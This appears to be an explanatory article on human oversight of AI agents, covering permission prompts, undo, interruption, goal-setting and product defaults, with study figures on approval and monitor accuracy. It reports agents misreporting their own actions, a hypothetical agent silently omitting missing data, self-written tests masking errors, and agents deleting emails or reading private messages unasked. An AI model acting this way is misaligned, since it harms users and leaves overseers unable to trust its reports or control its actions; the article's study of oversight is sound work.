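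Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind. Each volunteer decided on six safe requests and six that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
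| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the summary contained the same facts, and the difference between them in unsafe approvals could be chance. The summary saved people a few seconds. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

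Even the best prompt took twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, so this method suits a few important actions rather than every command. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a normal user would see. The summaries also depend on the monitoring software, which recognised 89% of violations in a separate test without people, so a user relying on them might never learn about the other 11%.

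The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues used it this way with one agent, the share of attempts that ended in an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. They tested blocking in different scenarios from those in the experiment with people, so the results don't show that blocking is better than a good prompt. But they suggest that a system that can explain a violation clearly can often prevent it too.

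### Actions that users can undo

If the user can reverse an action, they can wait until after the agent has acted to decide whether to accept it. For instance, an email agent could move messages to a bin that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them. Yue could then have restored hundreds of emails without having approved or refused any deletions in advance.

Requiring agents to ask for approval only before irreversible actions could remove most prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built with its models, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would ask for approval about eight times in 1,000 actions.

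That estimate may be too low for other kinds of work. Claude made the judgements from limited context, and about half of the actions were in software engineering, where developers usually keep earlier versions of their files. An agent that mostly makes phone calls and payments would take many more irreversible actions. Undo also doesn't restore privacy. Of the seven unwanted actions in Yan's study, a bin would have let the user recover the deleted timesheet, but it wouldn't have undone the assistant's reading of private messages.

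For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. The countdown corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since the action goes ahead if the user does nothing. This is sensible when a mistake takes a minute to repair, but the user should have to agree first if it would take a day.

Undo also fails if the user notices the mistake too late. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet may end up in a report, and restoring the spreadsheet won't correct copies of the report that people have already read. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts make an action's consequences and reversibility clearer. It would also help to include how long the user has to reverse the action, because "reversible" could mean five seconds or five months.

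### Watching and interrupting

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance than new users but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, the share of sessions that ran without any approvals rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those who had completed 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

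Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest in supervising. That is plausible, because someone who has stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And users who no longer see approval prompts can't use them to refuse an action, so they have to interrupt instead.

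The reasons for interrupting also suggest that users mostly had aims other than preventing harm. In 32% of cases, they interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped the agent because they had received enough help. The study doesn't show how many harmful actions users noticed in time, and we would need that number to compare interruption with approval.

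An interruption has to arrive before the damage is done, and it has to work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and a command that deletes a folder may take less than a second. Yue was paying attention and still couldn't stop her agent from her phone. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access without relying on the agent to read and obey a message.

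Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. But it argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow users down without necessarily making them safer. It would prefer a requirement that people be able to monitor agents and intervene effectively.

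### Setting goals and relying on reports

Many developers already have something close to goal-level control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model list the important decisions in each. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of decisions about how to do the work. Each user message led to about ten actions on average.

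This division uses people's knowledge well. Developers may have no opinion about which of two commands to run, but they usually know what the program is for. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Knowledge of the subject also seemed to matter. Users who appeared to be novices at the task reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those who appeared to be at an intermediate level or above. Users in other professions did almost as well as software specialists (26% versus 30%).

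A user who lets an agent choose the steps has to find out whether it met the goal, often from the agent's own report. Suppose a manager asks for total sales across 12 shops, but one shop's file is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 without saying so, the manager gets a wrong total and has no reason to question it. Mentioning the gap would let the manager find the file or accept a partial total.

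An agent's reports of its own steps can also be wrong. The most frequent error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between what an agent reported doing and what it did. In one case, the list of actions showed that the agent had selected 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Someone reading only the list would have approved the wrong dates.

Users therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. For example, Hossain and colleagues' software records each action separately, and a booking site can send its own confirmation. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how programmers increasingly rely on passing tests and screenshots. Such evidence is most useful if the agent can't alter it. An agent that writes both a program and its tests may misunderstand the request the same way in both, so the tests will pass even though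 the program is wrong.

### What agent products do by default

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, partly through default settings. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked new users to approve actions one by one. Since 14 August, new sessions on its main individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Customers on the Enterprise plan and those who connect through Anthropic's programming interface had to switch it on themselves at first, though Anthropic planned to change this too.

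Codex relies more on its sandbox and requires approval only for commands that need access outside it. In Auto-review mode, the automated reviewer approves or rejects these commands instead of the user. Codex also has a Full Access mode, which gives the agent far more freedom.

Claude Code can also use a sandbox, which limits the damage even when a reviewer makes a mistake. The sandbox doesn't separate changes the user wanted from those they didn't, so a reviewer helps by considering what the user asked for, though it may misjudge this. The sandbox matters most for users who worry mainly about losing files elsewhere on the computer, while those who worry about the agent doing more than they asked need a good reviewer.

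Agents that use websites have been less consistent. OpenAI designed Operator, a browsing agent released in 2025, to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences and to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. But when Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent products that year, most ran a whole task without asking anyone to confirm their progress. Some paused for the user, but typically to get a password or payment details rather than because they had reached a risky step.

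Fewer users of the main coding agents will now see a prompt before each action. Anyone who wants the prompt can still change the setting, and Anthropic lets administrators lock the setting for a whole organisation. Typing "confirm before acting" into a message, as Yue did, doesn't have the same effect.
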